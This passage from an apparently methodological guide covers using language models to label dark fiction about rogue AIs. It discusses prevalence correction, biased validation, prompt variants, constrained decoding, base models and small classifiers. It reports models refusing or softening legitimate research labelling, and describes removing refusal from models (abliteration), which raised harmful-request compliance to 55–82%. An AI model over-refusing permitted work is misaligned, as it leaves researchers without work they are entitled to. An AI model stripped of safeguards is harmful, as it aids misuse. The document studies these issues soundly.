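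The formula also becomes unstable when a labeller is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero. For Zephyr, which missed nearly three quarters of the offensive tweets in Kotte's study, the denominator would be 0.24, which would multiply any error in the numerator by more than four. Small measurement errors can also distort the estimate when a category is rare. In the corpus with 1% rogue-AI stories, a researcher who measured the false alarm rate as 6% instead of 5% would get a negative prevalence.

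*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several software packages for these calculations, but human labelling is the main expense.

### When the correction makes a comparison worse

Researchers often want to compare groups of stories, for example by decade or genre, but correcting every group with the same overall error rates can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose that 40% of the stories in each of two decades are rogue-AI stories, and that the labeller's false benign rate is always 25%. Its false alarm rate is 5% for the earlier decade but 15% for the later one, perhaps because newer stories have more dialogue. The labeller then marks 33% of the earlier stories and 39% of the later ones as rogue-AI stories, a 6-point difference even though the true shares are equal. Correcting both figures with the average false alarm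 rate of 10% increases the false difference to about 9 points.

This happened with real data in Yue and Vance's study of news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5's labels had produced a false rise in toxicity of 0.93 points per level of reply, and the standard correction increased it to 2.02. The formula divides every difference by the same number below one, so it enlarges false differences along with real ones.

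A researcher can avoid this by measuring the error rates separately in each group, though this requires more gold labels. Yue and Vance propose basing the estimate on human labels and using the model's scores mainly to decide which comments people should read. In their simulations, the margins of error were reliable with about 250 or more human labels.

### Why agreement can look too good

Researchers usually validate a labeller by reporting how often it agrees with people, normally counting only the items it labelled. In the worked example, the labeller is right about 7,515 of the 8,500 answered stories, or 88%. After allowing for chance, its agreement is 0.73, about the same as Johnson and colleagues accepted for their narrative labels. But it has correctly labelled only 75% of the full corpus. It has found 2,100 of the 4,000 rogue-AI stories, or 53%, but a test on only the answered stories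 would give 75%.

The score overstates the labeller's performance because the refusals removed many of the stories it was supposed to find. They may also have removed the stories it would have labelled least accurately, though nobody can know that without labels for them. Yue and Vance saw a mild form of this selection. They left out 198 comment threads because Claude Sonnet 5.5 had not given a valid answer for at least one comment in each. Human raters had called 9% of the comments in those threads toxic, compared with 7.5% in the remaining sample.

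Checking only what the model returns has the same weakness. Rosenbusch's package for labelling fictional characters shows the user 100 of the model's annotations to score. In a demonstration with *The Simpsons Movie*, 95 were completely correct. Rosenbusch notes that this check doesn't cover actions the model failed to annotate, so a scene the model refused to annotate would leave the score unchanged.

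A labeller can also agree closely with human raters and still produce a wrong total or a wrong trend. For this reason, *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which used models to label attitudes to homelessness, reports the gap in prevalence alongside agreement. Yue and Vance proved that, for their news comments, a labeller with an agreement score of 0.9 could show toxicity falling by 1.30 points per level of reply or rising by 1.65, even if it flagged exactly as many comments as the human raters.

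A fair test would draw the gold sample from the whole corpus before the labeller sees it, and would count a refusal as a failure to label. People should also read the discarded items. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used another language model to recheck 500 comments that an earlier filter had discarded, and acknowledges that human labels would have been a stronger check. Human labels matter more for dark fiction, because a second model may refuse the same stories or give them milder labels.

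### Testing with matched stories

Gold labels show how often a labeller fails but not what makes it fail. Rogue-AI stories differ from other stories in many ways, including their length, age and vocabulary. A better test uses several versions of one plot, and changes only the feature under suspicion. The Petrel story could have these four versions, shortened here:

| Villain | Mild wording | Graphic wording |
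|---|---|---|
| AI | Petrel, the ship's computer, faked a leak to delay its replacement. Brandt went to look, and died. | Petrel, the ship's computer, faked a leak to delay its replacement. Brandt went to look, and choked while clawing at her torn air line. |
| Human | Orlov, the first mate, faked a leak to delay his replacement. Brandt went to look, and died. | Orlov, the first mate, faked a leak to delay his replacement. Brandt went to look, and choked while clawing at her torn air line. |

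If the definitions refer to "the villain" instead of "the AI", all four versions have the same gold labels, with deception, self-preservation and harm present and power-seeking absent. Human readers should confirm this, because rewriting can change the plot by accident. If a mild version left out the fake leak, for example, it would no longer contain the deception, and a labeller would be right to mark deception as absent.

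If the labeller refuses or softens the graphic versions more often, the wording is the cause. If it treats Petrel differently from Orlov, the cause is the kind of villain. It might mark power-seeking as present only for the computer, which would suggest that it is basing the label on genre. The test can also show a combined effect, such as refusals only when the death is graphic and the killer is an AI.

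Suppose a researcher writes 100 plots, each in a graphic and a mild version, and the labeller refuses 30 of the graphic versions and 5 of the mild ones. The difference is 25 percentage points, plus or minus roughly 9. That is enough to show that graphic wording causes refusals, but detecting a much smaller effect would require more plots.

Each version also needs several runs, because labels vary by chance. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel the same comments in a later batch, 2.4% of its toxicity labels changed. Refusals can vary more, as they did in the repeated attempts on the Swiss rulings. Running all versions on the same day with the same settings prevents a change in the model from looking like an effect of the story.

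Nobody seems to have published such a test on fiction, but the method has worked elsewhere. Yue and Vance used it when they replaced "you" with the third person. Matched prompts in *Refusal Is Not Scored* showed that Llama refused more often for North Koreans, which none of seven automatic bias measures had detected. Each measure scored one reply at a time, so none could compare refusal rates between groups. With refusals included in the scoring, most of the measures that could tell replies apart rated the refusals as unbiased, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to face less bias. Storing refusals as "none" has the same effect on a story corpus, because the stories that the labeller refuses most often look the most harmless. The paper recommends reporting refusals as a separate result for each group.

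### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change the answer to a research question. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, including tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey answers. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

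The larger models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. Random labels would have been wrong about 53% of the time. A conclusion counted as wrong if the machine labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a real one, or reversed its direction. The machine labels reversed 4% to 16% of the real differences, depending on the model. Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, it misestimated the size by 41% to 77% on average.

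These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, whatever their proportions in actual research, so they don't mean that a third of published findings are wrong. The test also depends on whether a result passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and errors were most common close to it. The strongest model was GPT-4o, which is now far out of date, and none of the texts listed were fiction. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but high accuracy did not guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task, some labels scored 0.93 out of 1 for accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

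The team calls the problem "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. It can happen unintentionally, because every researcher has to choose a model and a prompt, but it is also easy to do on purpose. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, and for 69.7% of them when only the seven best models were used.

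Human labels protected against false findings better than a more capable model did. The rate of false findings was about 10% with 100 human labels alone, and 30% to 38% when human and machine labels were mixed without a correction. Statistical corrections lowered the rate to about the level of human labels alone or below it, but they made researchers miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. The overall error rate was lowest, at about 20%, with 1,000 human labels alone. This fits the worked example, in which the corrected figure depended almost entirely on the 600 hand labels.

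Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model, prompt and hypotheses before the analysis and reporting every combination tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further and proposes that researchers commit to running their analysis on the next model released, which they cannot have tried in advance. In its test, seven combinations of settings had produced a false result with an older model, and only one of them did so with the new one. A project on dark fiction that adopted this plan would also need a new sample of refused stories, because the new model might refuse different ones.

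## Changing the prompt and the form of the answer

Before switching to another model, a researcher can try changing the request. Some changes make the model more willing to answer, and others aim to make its answers more accurate. A prompt can reduce refusals without improving accuracy, so evaluating it requires gold labels as well as a count of refusals.

### Stating the setting

The simplest change is to tell the model who is asking and why. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the user's request. They used 500 of their requests to translate or summarise Swiss criminal rulings. Llama had refused or added a disclaimer to half of these and completed the other half normally.

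In one system prompt, the team told the model only that it was a helpful assistant, and in another, one sentence long, that it was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. In a detailed version, they added a description of the work and asked for precise, neutral and faithful output. In the longest version, they also explained that some documents contained violent or explicit material, that this was a legitimate part of the court's work, and that the model should reproduce it without refusing, softening or adding warnings.

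The single sentence about the court halved Llama's refusals and reduced its disclaimers. The version with explicit permission mainly reduced disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals, possibly because it mentions violence, explicit material and refusing. These words could trigger refusals, like the triggers that Xue and colleagues found, but the Swiss experiment did not test this explanation. Writing the system prompt in the language of the request reduced refusals further.

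The halving may be an overestimate. Some of Llama's failures are random, so it would have succeeded on some of the failed requests at a second attempt anyway. That doesn't explain the difference between the short and long prompts, because the team tried both on the same requests. But they ran each prompt only once per request, and they say a larger test is needed to confirm the effects.

For a fiction project, the equivalent would be a plain, true sentence, such as "You are labelling passages from published stories for a study of how fiction portrays AI." This may not be enough, since some refusals remained with both the anthropologist's role in the gun violence study and the explanation given to Claude Opus 5.

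Kotte's study of tweets suggests that stating a purpose also does little to improve the labels themselves. Even the plainest of its four prompts described the task as labelling text "for a research dataset", yet with that prompt Zephyr missed most of the offensive tweets.

### Roles, warnings and reasoning

Two of Kotte's other three prompts changed the model's role. The safety version described the model as a responsible assistant, committed to avoiding harm, whose alignment with human values was under evaluation. The depersonalised version described it as a deterministic function that maps text to labels. The third prompt, the reasoning version, let the model reason briefly before choosing a label.

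| Quantity estimated | Model | Gold | Plain | Safety | Depersonalised | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets against abortion | Zephyr | 67.5% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| Tweets against abortion | Mistral | 67.5% | 43.9% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 53.9% |
| Tweets against abortion | Qwen2.5 | 67.5% | 43.9% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 40.7% |
| Hateful tweets | Zephyr | 43.0% | 43.0% | 40.4% | 36.6% | 47.0% |
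| Hateful tweets | Mistral | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 65.0% |
| Hateful tweets | Qwen2.5 | 43.0% | 70.6% | 68.6% | 67.8% | 68.0% |

No prompt helped every model. The safety prompt moved Zephyr and Mistral further from the true share of tweets against abortion, and Qwen2.5 slightly closer to it. Differences of two or three points could be chance in a sample of 280 tweets, but Mistral's drop of almost seven points with the safety prompt is harder to dismiss. The reasoning prompt raised Mistral's estimate by ten points and lowered Qwen2.5's by three. Mistral's estimates with the safety and reasoning prompts differ by 16.8 points, which leaves researchers a lot of room to pick a convenient answer, even unintentionally.

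Zephyr's estimates of hate speech show why the total is a poor test of a new prompt. With reasoning, Zephyr missed 20.2% of the hateful tweets, down from 31.6% without it. But its misses had been cancelling out its false alarms, so catching more of the hateful tweets raised its estimate of the total from exactly right to four points too high.

Telling a model that it is under evaluation may cause new errors. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested whether models base their labels on the text or on memory. The models read invented texts about public figures, and the same texts with unfamiliar names. If the text gave no clue to a person's occupation, the correct label was "cannot determine", even for a famous actor. Instructions that threatened the model with evaluation increased the rate of answers from memory by 8.7 percentage points, and instructions that rewarded specific answers increased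 it by 12.4 points. Famous fictional AIs could cause the same error. A labeller that recognises HAL 9000 in a scene where he only plays chess might mark harm as present because of what he does elsewhere in the film.

Reasoning has another drawback when the category is rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning at classifying AI prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Reasoning improved overall accuracy. But when false alarms were limited to 1% of the safe texts, a version of Llama trained for the task found 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. The model tended to become more certain as it reasoned, including when it was wrong. In one case, it raised its probability that a safe text was unsafe from 9% to 99%.

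Suppose 100 of 10,000 web documents are rogue-AI stories and these rates apply. Without reasoning, the model would find 40 of the stories and wrongly flag about 99 other documents. With reasoning, it would find 14 with the same number of false alarms. With reasoning and its ordinary threshold, it would find 77 but wrongly flag about 1,500 documents. A test set with equal numbers of rogue-AI and other stories would hide this problem. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes kept most of the advantages of each.

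### Definitions and examples

A clearer definition might reduce wrong labels. Casanova and colleagues had nine models label posts from five collections covering social media, news comments, forums and game chat. The models first received only the category's name, such as "toxic". The team then added the collection's own definition, four labelled examples, or both, and tried software that chooses examples automatically.

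Average accuracy was 80.3% with the name alone, 82.0% with the definition, 81.5% with the examples, 81.6% with both, and 80.2% with the automatically chosen examples. The net gain was small because the additions corrected only about a third of the original errors and also made some correct labels wrong.

The errors that models made confidently were the hardest to correct. The additions fixed 51.8% of errors made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90%. When the team added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, the models had corrected only 18.7% of their errors by the third step. Larger models were not easier to correct. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters corrected 44.2% of its errors, while a Qwen model with 72 billion corrected 27.8%.

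Wrong definitions shifted the models' totals. Narrow definitions from other collections made the totals 7 to 12 percentage points too low, and the broadest definitions made them 9 to 13 points too high. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it did not reveal the errors. On the news comments, average accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition, so it makes sense to try several reasonable definitions of "deception" or "harm" and report how much the estimate changes.

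All nine models had been through post-training, so Casanova and colleagues could not tell whether the persistent errors came from safety training or from limited ability.

A model may also respond more to a category's name than to its definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping definitions between labels. If "rally" were given the definition of a march, for example, a model following the definitions would label a march as a "rally". Mistral 7B followed the swapped definitions for 10.8% of American news reports about protests and kept to the original meanings for 55.8%. For sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%. The remaining answers matched neither or were invalid.

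No real project would mislabel its categories like this, and Mistral 7B is a small, old model. But a category's name can easily conflict with its definition in milder ways. "Power-seeking", for instance, suggests something broader than the definition used for Petrel. Renaming the category "tries to gain new control" might work better than adding another paragraph to the definition.

Labelled examples had more influence. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, Mishra and colleagues added the most similar labelled texts to each prompt, and Mistral's score rose from 0.55 to 0.77 out of 1. Much of the gain came from the examples' labels. On the two tasks with large gains, copying the most common label among the examples, without a language model, gave 74% to 93% of the improvement. Randomly chosen examples lowered the scores, and when the team changed the examples' labels, the model's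 answers tended to change with them. Dark fiction examples with softened labels would therefore probably make the labeller soften its labels too. The examples should also include gentle stories, as a gold sample should.

### Restricting the answer to a fixed list

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) points out that when a parser fails to find the label in a free reply, it records a wrong label instead of reporting an error. This could have happened when Wuhrmann and colleagues had a model sort court passages into six topics. Their software recorded any reply it did not recognise as "other", so it would have recorded a refusal the same way.

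Constrained decoding prevents such failures. At each step, the software blocks every token that would lead to an answer outside the permitted list. If the list contains only "present" and "absent", the model cannot begin with "I'm sorry". Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested 11 open models and found that the blocking itself did little damage to accuracy. The loss often blamed on it came mostly from differences in prompts and answer formats. But a passage that the model would otherwise refuse is a special case, because the blocking then removes the model's most likely answer.

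Suppose a researcher asks whether harm is present in Petrel's story, and the model gives its possible first words these probabilities, invented for illustration:

| First word | Normal probability | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| "I", as in "I can't help with this" | 90% | 0% |
| "Absent" | 6% | 67% |
| "Present" | 3% | 33% |
| Anything else | 1% | 0% |

The refusal disappears and the results table records harm as "absent", although Brandt dies. The label depends on a slight preference between two words that the model was unlikely to use. Another model might prefer "present", so forced labels could be arbitrary. If models that are inclined to refuse also tend to prefer the milder word, the labels would be consistently too mild. The researcher would have set a visible refusal aside for people to sample and label, but this error looks like any other answer.

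However, restricting the answer to a short list may prevent a refusal rather than just hide it. In the experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues, lettered answers kept the refusal from forming, so a model given a short list may actually do the task. Its label can still be wrong. Kotte required a single label from a fixed list in all four prompts, and the large errors remained.

Commercial models can still refuse when a researcher requests a fixed format. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs*, the refusal arrives in a separate field. Anthropic's November 2025 guide *Structured outputs* states that a refusal "takes precedence" over the format.

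OpenAI notes that a model may invent values to fill the format when the input doesn't suit it, and suggests allowing an empty answer. A list of labels for fiction could include "declined to label", which keeps refusals visible, and "the passage does not say", which lets the labeller answer honestly when a short excerpt leaves out the motive. However, a model with a neutrality bias may overuse "the passage does not say".

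### Reading the probabilities of the labels

Researchers who run an open model themselves can skip the written reply. *System1-Arena* (2026) describes ending the prompt where the model's answer would begin and having software read the probability of each permitted label, such as A, B, C or D. This gives researchers a score, and they can choose how high it must be before a story counts as containing deception. Chegini and colleagues found such scores much more useful than asking a model how confident it was. At a false alarm rate of 1%, they detected none of the harmful items in several test sets using stated confidence.

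The most probable label is not always the one the model would write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two for six models on 414 survey questions about public issues. The most probable option differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch. On a separate set of questions about moral scenarios, the smallest model refused every one in writing, but an answer could still be read from its probabilities each time, so anyone looking only at the probabilities would have missed the refusals.

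Some of the mismatch had nothing to do with safety. When the prompt contained a sample answer of "C", the largest model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more reliable than first-token probabilities, especially on sensitive topics. Models have changed a lot since then, but researchers can easily check a new one by comparing both kinds of answer on a few hundred stories.

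It also helps to save the total probability of the permitted labels before rescaling it to 100%. In the example from Petrel's story, the total would be only 9%, which suggests that the model was going to write something else. Some models begin with a harmless phrase such as "My answer is", so a low total is a reason to read the written reply rather than proof of a refusal. Wang and colleagues found that asking for a single letter generally reduced refusals.

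### Asking about events in the story

Categories such as "deception" and "harm" invite a moral judgement as well as a factual one. A researcher can instead ask about the events and let a short program work out the categories:

| Category | Questions | Answers for Petrel |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Does the AI state something it knows to be false? | Yes |
| Self-preservation | Does anyone plan to shut down, replace or alter the AI? Does the AI act to prevent or delay this? | Yes, yes |
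| Power-seeking | Does the AI try to gain control, access or resources it did not have? | No |
| Harm | Is a person injured or killed? Did an act of the AI lead to this? | Yes, yes |

The questions about harm leave out whether Petrel meant Brandt to die, which leaves less room for leniency. The question about power-seeking doesn't use that term, which should make it harder for the model to rely on its own idea of the category. People can also check each answer against a particular sentence in the story.

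Support for this approach is mostly indirect. OpenAI recommends splitting a task into simpler parts when structured answers contain mistakes. The Swiss judging models agreed better on refusals than on softening, which also supports the approach, though refusals may simply be easier to recognise.

Splitting a category into two questions that both need a "yes" also tends to increase missed cases and reduce false alarms. Suppose a labeller wrongly answers "no" to 10% of the questions whose answer is "yes", and wrongly answers "yes" to 5% of those whose answer is "no". If the errors are independent, it will find only 81% of the true cases, but it will give two yeses to only 0.25% of the stories that should get two noes. This would suit a large web corpus, where false alarms do the most damage, but missed cases would matter more in a collection made up mostly of dark stories.

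Asking the model separately whether the story presents the AI's conduct as right distinguishes depicting an act from endorsing it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used a similar distinction in a prompt for labelling web pages. "Toxic" pages promote harm, "topical" pages discuss or report it, and "safe" pages have nothing to do with it. The team estimated that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in large web collections were toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were topical. A single "harmful" label would therefore probably cover more pages that discuss harm than pages that promote it.

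With GPT-4o as the labeller, the prompt found 79% of the toxic pages in a test set of 491 expert-labelled pages, and 87% of the pages it marked as toxic were toxic. It did worse on hate and violence, finding 61% of the toxic pages. The team attributes this to pages that only report a violent act or a hateful statement. A story can likewise describe a killing without approving of it, so models may have the same trouble with fiction. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that systems make a related mistake when they flag posts that quote hateful claims to rebut them, and that teaching models the difference between using and mentioning a claim helps.

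The endorsement question should probably go in a separate request, after the factual questions. Chu and colleagues found that models often withheld a translation after judging that the passage broke the rules, and a moral verdict might similarly affect later labels.

A prompt that works with one model may fail with another. Mendu and colleagues refined their prompt on GPT-4o. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages, Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 found 3%.

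## Changing the model: base models, permissive models and small classifiers

When Mendu and colleagues gave several models the same prompt, GPT-4o found far more toxic web pages than the others, so the choice of model can matter as much as the prompt's wording. A researcher whose labeller refuses or softens dark stories could switch to a base model, which has had no safety training, or to a permissive model, which follows instructions and rarely refuses. A small classifier trained only to label these stories cannot refuse, but it can still return wrong labels, as can the other two.

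### How a base model labels a story

A base model only continues text. After the Petrel passage and a question about deception, it might answer the question, add a second question or carry on with the story. The researcher therefore writes a document in which the natural next word is a label:

> Passage: The lift's computer told the guests that the roof was open. It had locked the roof door itself an hour earlier.
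> Deception: present
>
> Passage: The harbour robot warned the crew about the ice, and they turned back in time.
> Deception: absent
>
> Passage: Nothing was wrong with the coolant loop. Petrel, the ship's computer, had checked it twice...
> Deception:

The researcher can let the model write the next word, or read the probabilities of the two permitted labels and ignore everything else. Suppose the model gives "present" 24% and "absent" 6%. The score for deception is then:

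P(present) / [P(present) + P(absent)] = 0.24 / 0.30 = 80%

With a safety-trained model, this calculation can hide a refusal that the model would otherwise have written. A base model has not been trained to refuse. Its training data may include many chatbot refusals from the web, which it could imitate, but a series of labelled passages in the prompt makes that unlikely.

Base models also seem to pick up the relevant concepts early. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the open model OLMo 3 through 25 stages of training, using short moral stories, fables and ethical examples. At every stage, a simple classifier could detect moral content from the model's activations with 100% accuracy. The refusal direction, by contrast, had only a weak precursor in the base model and took shape during post-training. A labeller needs at least the ability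 to detect moral content, but this is much easier than working out who lied to whom, so the result doesn't prove that a base model would label well.

### Base models on literary and linguistic questions

The LALA benchmark results look discouraging at first. Foster and colleagues compared two base models with post-trained versions from the same families on 222 questions. Scores are percentages of the maximum and include partial credit. Human assessors marked answers to the original questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol marked answers to reworded ones.

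| Model family | Marked by | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | People | 2.5% | 34.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | People | 2.7% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.9% | 34.6% |

Blank replies do not explain the gap. On the 187 questions for which all 17 models returned some text, both base models scored 2.9%.

The way the questions were asked explains more. Each base model received a bare question with no worked examples, had less room to answer than its post-trained counterpart, and had to write an analysis. One question concerned the reply "Drop the lore man", which can mean either "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". To get full marks, a model had to explain both readings. A labeller only has to choose from a list, and a model may be able to make a distinction it cannot explain. Foster and colleagues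 cite a 2023 study by Hu and Levy, in which models recognised grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answered explicit questions about them. They also cite evidence that instruction training can make a model worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, as measured by the probabilities it assigns to them.

The LALA scores are a good reason not to ask a base model a plain question, but they give little evidence of how the same model would do with examples and a closed list of labels.

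### Base models with worked examples

Two studies come closer to labelling, though neither used fiction. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 base models judge whether an answer to a question was true, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Each prompt ended with "I think this Claim is", and the model's label was whichever of "True" and "False" it assigned the higher probability.

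Without examples, the base models' accuracy was often no better than guessing, even with a prompt that Anthropic had optimised for base models. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers put as many correctly labelled examples as would fit in the prompt (160 for the comparison of replies) or trained the model on such examples. A base model that performs poorly without examples can therefore be a decent labeller when given them.

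The team also developed a method that needs no human labels. It starts from about eight randomly labelled items, then searches for a full set of consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another. On the first two tasks, it matched the results from correct labels. It also beat commercial chat models on all three tasks, but those models received no examples, so the comparison doesn't show that post-training had damaged their judgement.

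This method would let a project label dark fiction without anyone having to read it, but it can only recover concepts that are already natural to the model. It did no better than chance when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun". It could fail on a project's definition of power-seeking for the same reason. The definition used for Petrel excludes an AI that merely wants to keep its position, and a model can't infer that exclusion unless somebody supplies it.

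*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models adapt to a task described only in the prompt. The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Each model read a description and some worked examples, then predicted the next answer, such as how a particular person would respond to a survey question. The researchers tried three prompt formats with the instruction-tuned models and kept the best result. Instruction tuning still significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7.

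Some of the losses were small. On one set of survey answers, base Gemma was right 42.1% of the time and the tuned version 40.4%. The pattern reversed on tests of general ability, where tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. To label a story, a model has to follow the plot, which favours the tuned version, and apply somebody else's definition, which may favour the base model.

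Sorensen and colleagues suspect that tuning gives models strong expectations that examples cannot easily override. That would fit Casanova and colleagues' finding that definitions and examples corrected only about a third of the errors made by nine post-trained models. The base versions of Gemma and Qwen were also better calibrated in all ten comparisons: their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This helps a researcher who wants to set a threshold for counting a story as deceptive.

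None of this isolates the effect of safety training, because base and tuned models differ in other ways too. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how a base model and its safety-trained version label dark fiction. OLMo 3 would suit such a test because its developers release versions from several stages of training. A researcher could give each version the same stories and examples and see at which stage the labels become milder or harsher.

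### Ordinary models that rarely refuse

Some ordinary models are permissive. In the Swiss study, Qwen3 32B produced no refusals or disclaimers on the court's most severe rulings, and Apertus and Gemma 4 almost never refused. Qwen3 32B does have safety training, and it refused most of the truly harmful requests in tests by Li and colleagues. A model can thus refuse to help with a crime and still process a description of one, which is what a labeller needs. Trying several ordinary models on the darkest stories in a corpus takes little effort and may make more drastic changes unnecessary.

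Wuhrmann and colleagues wanted each of their benchmark's 100 passages in four languages, but most mainstream models refused to translate some of them. They chose Grok 4.3 because its safeguards are comparatively weak, and told it not to censor, soften or omit anything. A manual check of some translations found them faithful, though there was no second translation to compare them with. The check matters because a model that agrees to every request could still soften the text. A filter can also block requests to a permissive model, as happened with some of the harmful requests that Li and colleagues sent to a related model, Grok 4.20.

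A model's willingness to label texts is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Falcon 7B, the least cautious of the open models that Rogers and Zhang tested, still misidentified which side some posts about the war in Ukraine supported.

Casanova and colleagues found a link between a model's own explanation of a category and its accuracy, which suggests a quick way to compare permissive models without labelled data. Measures of how well a model had memorised the posts did not help predict accuracy. A researcher could ask each candidate what counts as power-seeking by an AI, and be wary of any whose answer includes every attempt to avoid shutdown. The correlation was moderate, so this check can shorten a list of candidates but can't replace a test against gold labels.

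### Models with refusal removed

Some permissive models are ordinary models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse. Wuhrmann and colleagues compared the original Llama 3.3 70B with an altered version:

| Measure | Original | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on court rulings | 6.8% | 0% |
| Disclaimers on court rulings | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge score (MMLU) | 81.3 | 80.6 |
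| Truthfulness score (TruthfulQA) | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 55.5% |

The refusals disappeared, and three judging models rated the altered version's translations only 0.01 to 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale. About two thirds of the disclaimers remained, so a parser would still have to handle them. It is harder to tell what the loss in truthfulness means for labelling, because TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions about the world, not whether it describes a text accurately.

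The rise in harmful compliance would not spoil any labels, but it creates a risk for anyone who hosts the model. Another altered version of the same Llama model, publicly available for download, complied with 82.5% of the harmful requests. Wuhrmann's team did not release their version and envisage such a model running only on a court's own computers, behind access controls. A research group would need similar precautions. Qwen3 32B handled the same rulings without refusing, so most projects seem to have little reason to host an altered model.

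The best argument for an altered model is that it might also stop softening, though nobody has shown this for labels. In the Swiss comparison, the altered Llama softened fewer of its summaries, but that result comes from a single judge, and judges often disagree about softening.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, provide indirect support. They tested four large models, and versions of them with refusal removed, on harmless questions that look harmful. The questions were in six languages, and another model chose the more useful answer in each pair. The researchers mainly wanted to know how much more safety training reduced usefulness in other languages than in English. On the hardest questions, extra refusals accounted for most of this difference. On the two easier sets, the refusal gap was close to zero in most cases, but a difference in usefulness remained. When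 both versions answered, the judge's reasons most often concerned how practical and complete the answers were. A model that leaves out practical advice may also leave a murder out of a summary, but it can't omit details in this way when it only has to choose between "present" and "absent".

Other evidence suggests that removing refusal may not change a model's labels. When Reblitz-Richardson removed refusal from OLMo 3, its refusal rate on the test requests fell from 25% to zero, but its performance on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 compared with 0.75). In that model, refusal seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm, and moral judgement on much more. If a labeller marks harm as absent in Petrel's story because it judges Brandt's death to be an accident, removing refusal might not change that label. The separation was less clear in the other models tested, and in a Llama model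 refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content, so the effect of removing refusal on labels could differ between models.

Removing a model's refusals, usually called abliteration, can also change judgements unrelated to refusing. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had original and abliterated versions of two models predict whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall each week. The original models completed all 10,800 of their predictions without refusing. Even so, the abliterated Gemma 4 predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen3 did so 7.4 points more often. Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

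The altered models still followed the required format almost perfectly, so checking the output would not have revealed a problem. Share prices are very different from fiction, and we can't tell from this result whether labels would become milder or harsher. But it means error rates and confidence thresholds measured on the original model may not apply to the altered one.

Problems with the model files can also invalidate results. Fafuła downloaded an altered Gemma whose outdated prompt template garbled the instructions, and had to discard a full set of results. In an earlier pilot, the original and altered versions had been compressed with different software, and the main finding disappeared once that difference was removed. A researcher who compares an altered labeller with its original should check that both receive exactly the same text.

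### Small classifiers

A small classifier avoids refusals because it writes no text. It takes in a passage and returns a number for each category. Johnson and colleagues built a pair of such classifiers, called NarraBERT, for their study of narrative in web text. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on Gemma's labels to make the pair, then used it to label the final 13 million passages.

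NarraBERT lost little accuracy in the copying. For characters and setting, the team checked the large models against one half of its hand-rated passages and NarraBERT against the other. Agreement with the human ratings averaged 0.71 for the three large models the team had considered and 0.68 for NarraBERT. For the order and causes of events, Gemma scored 0.78 out of 1 and NarraBERT 0.75.

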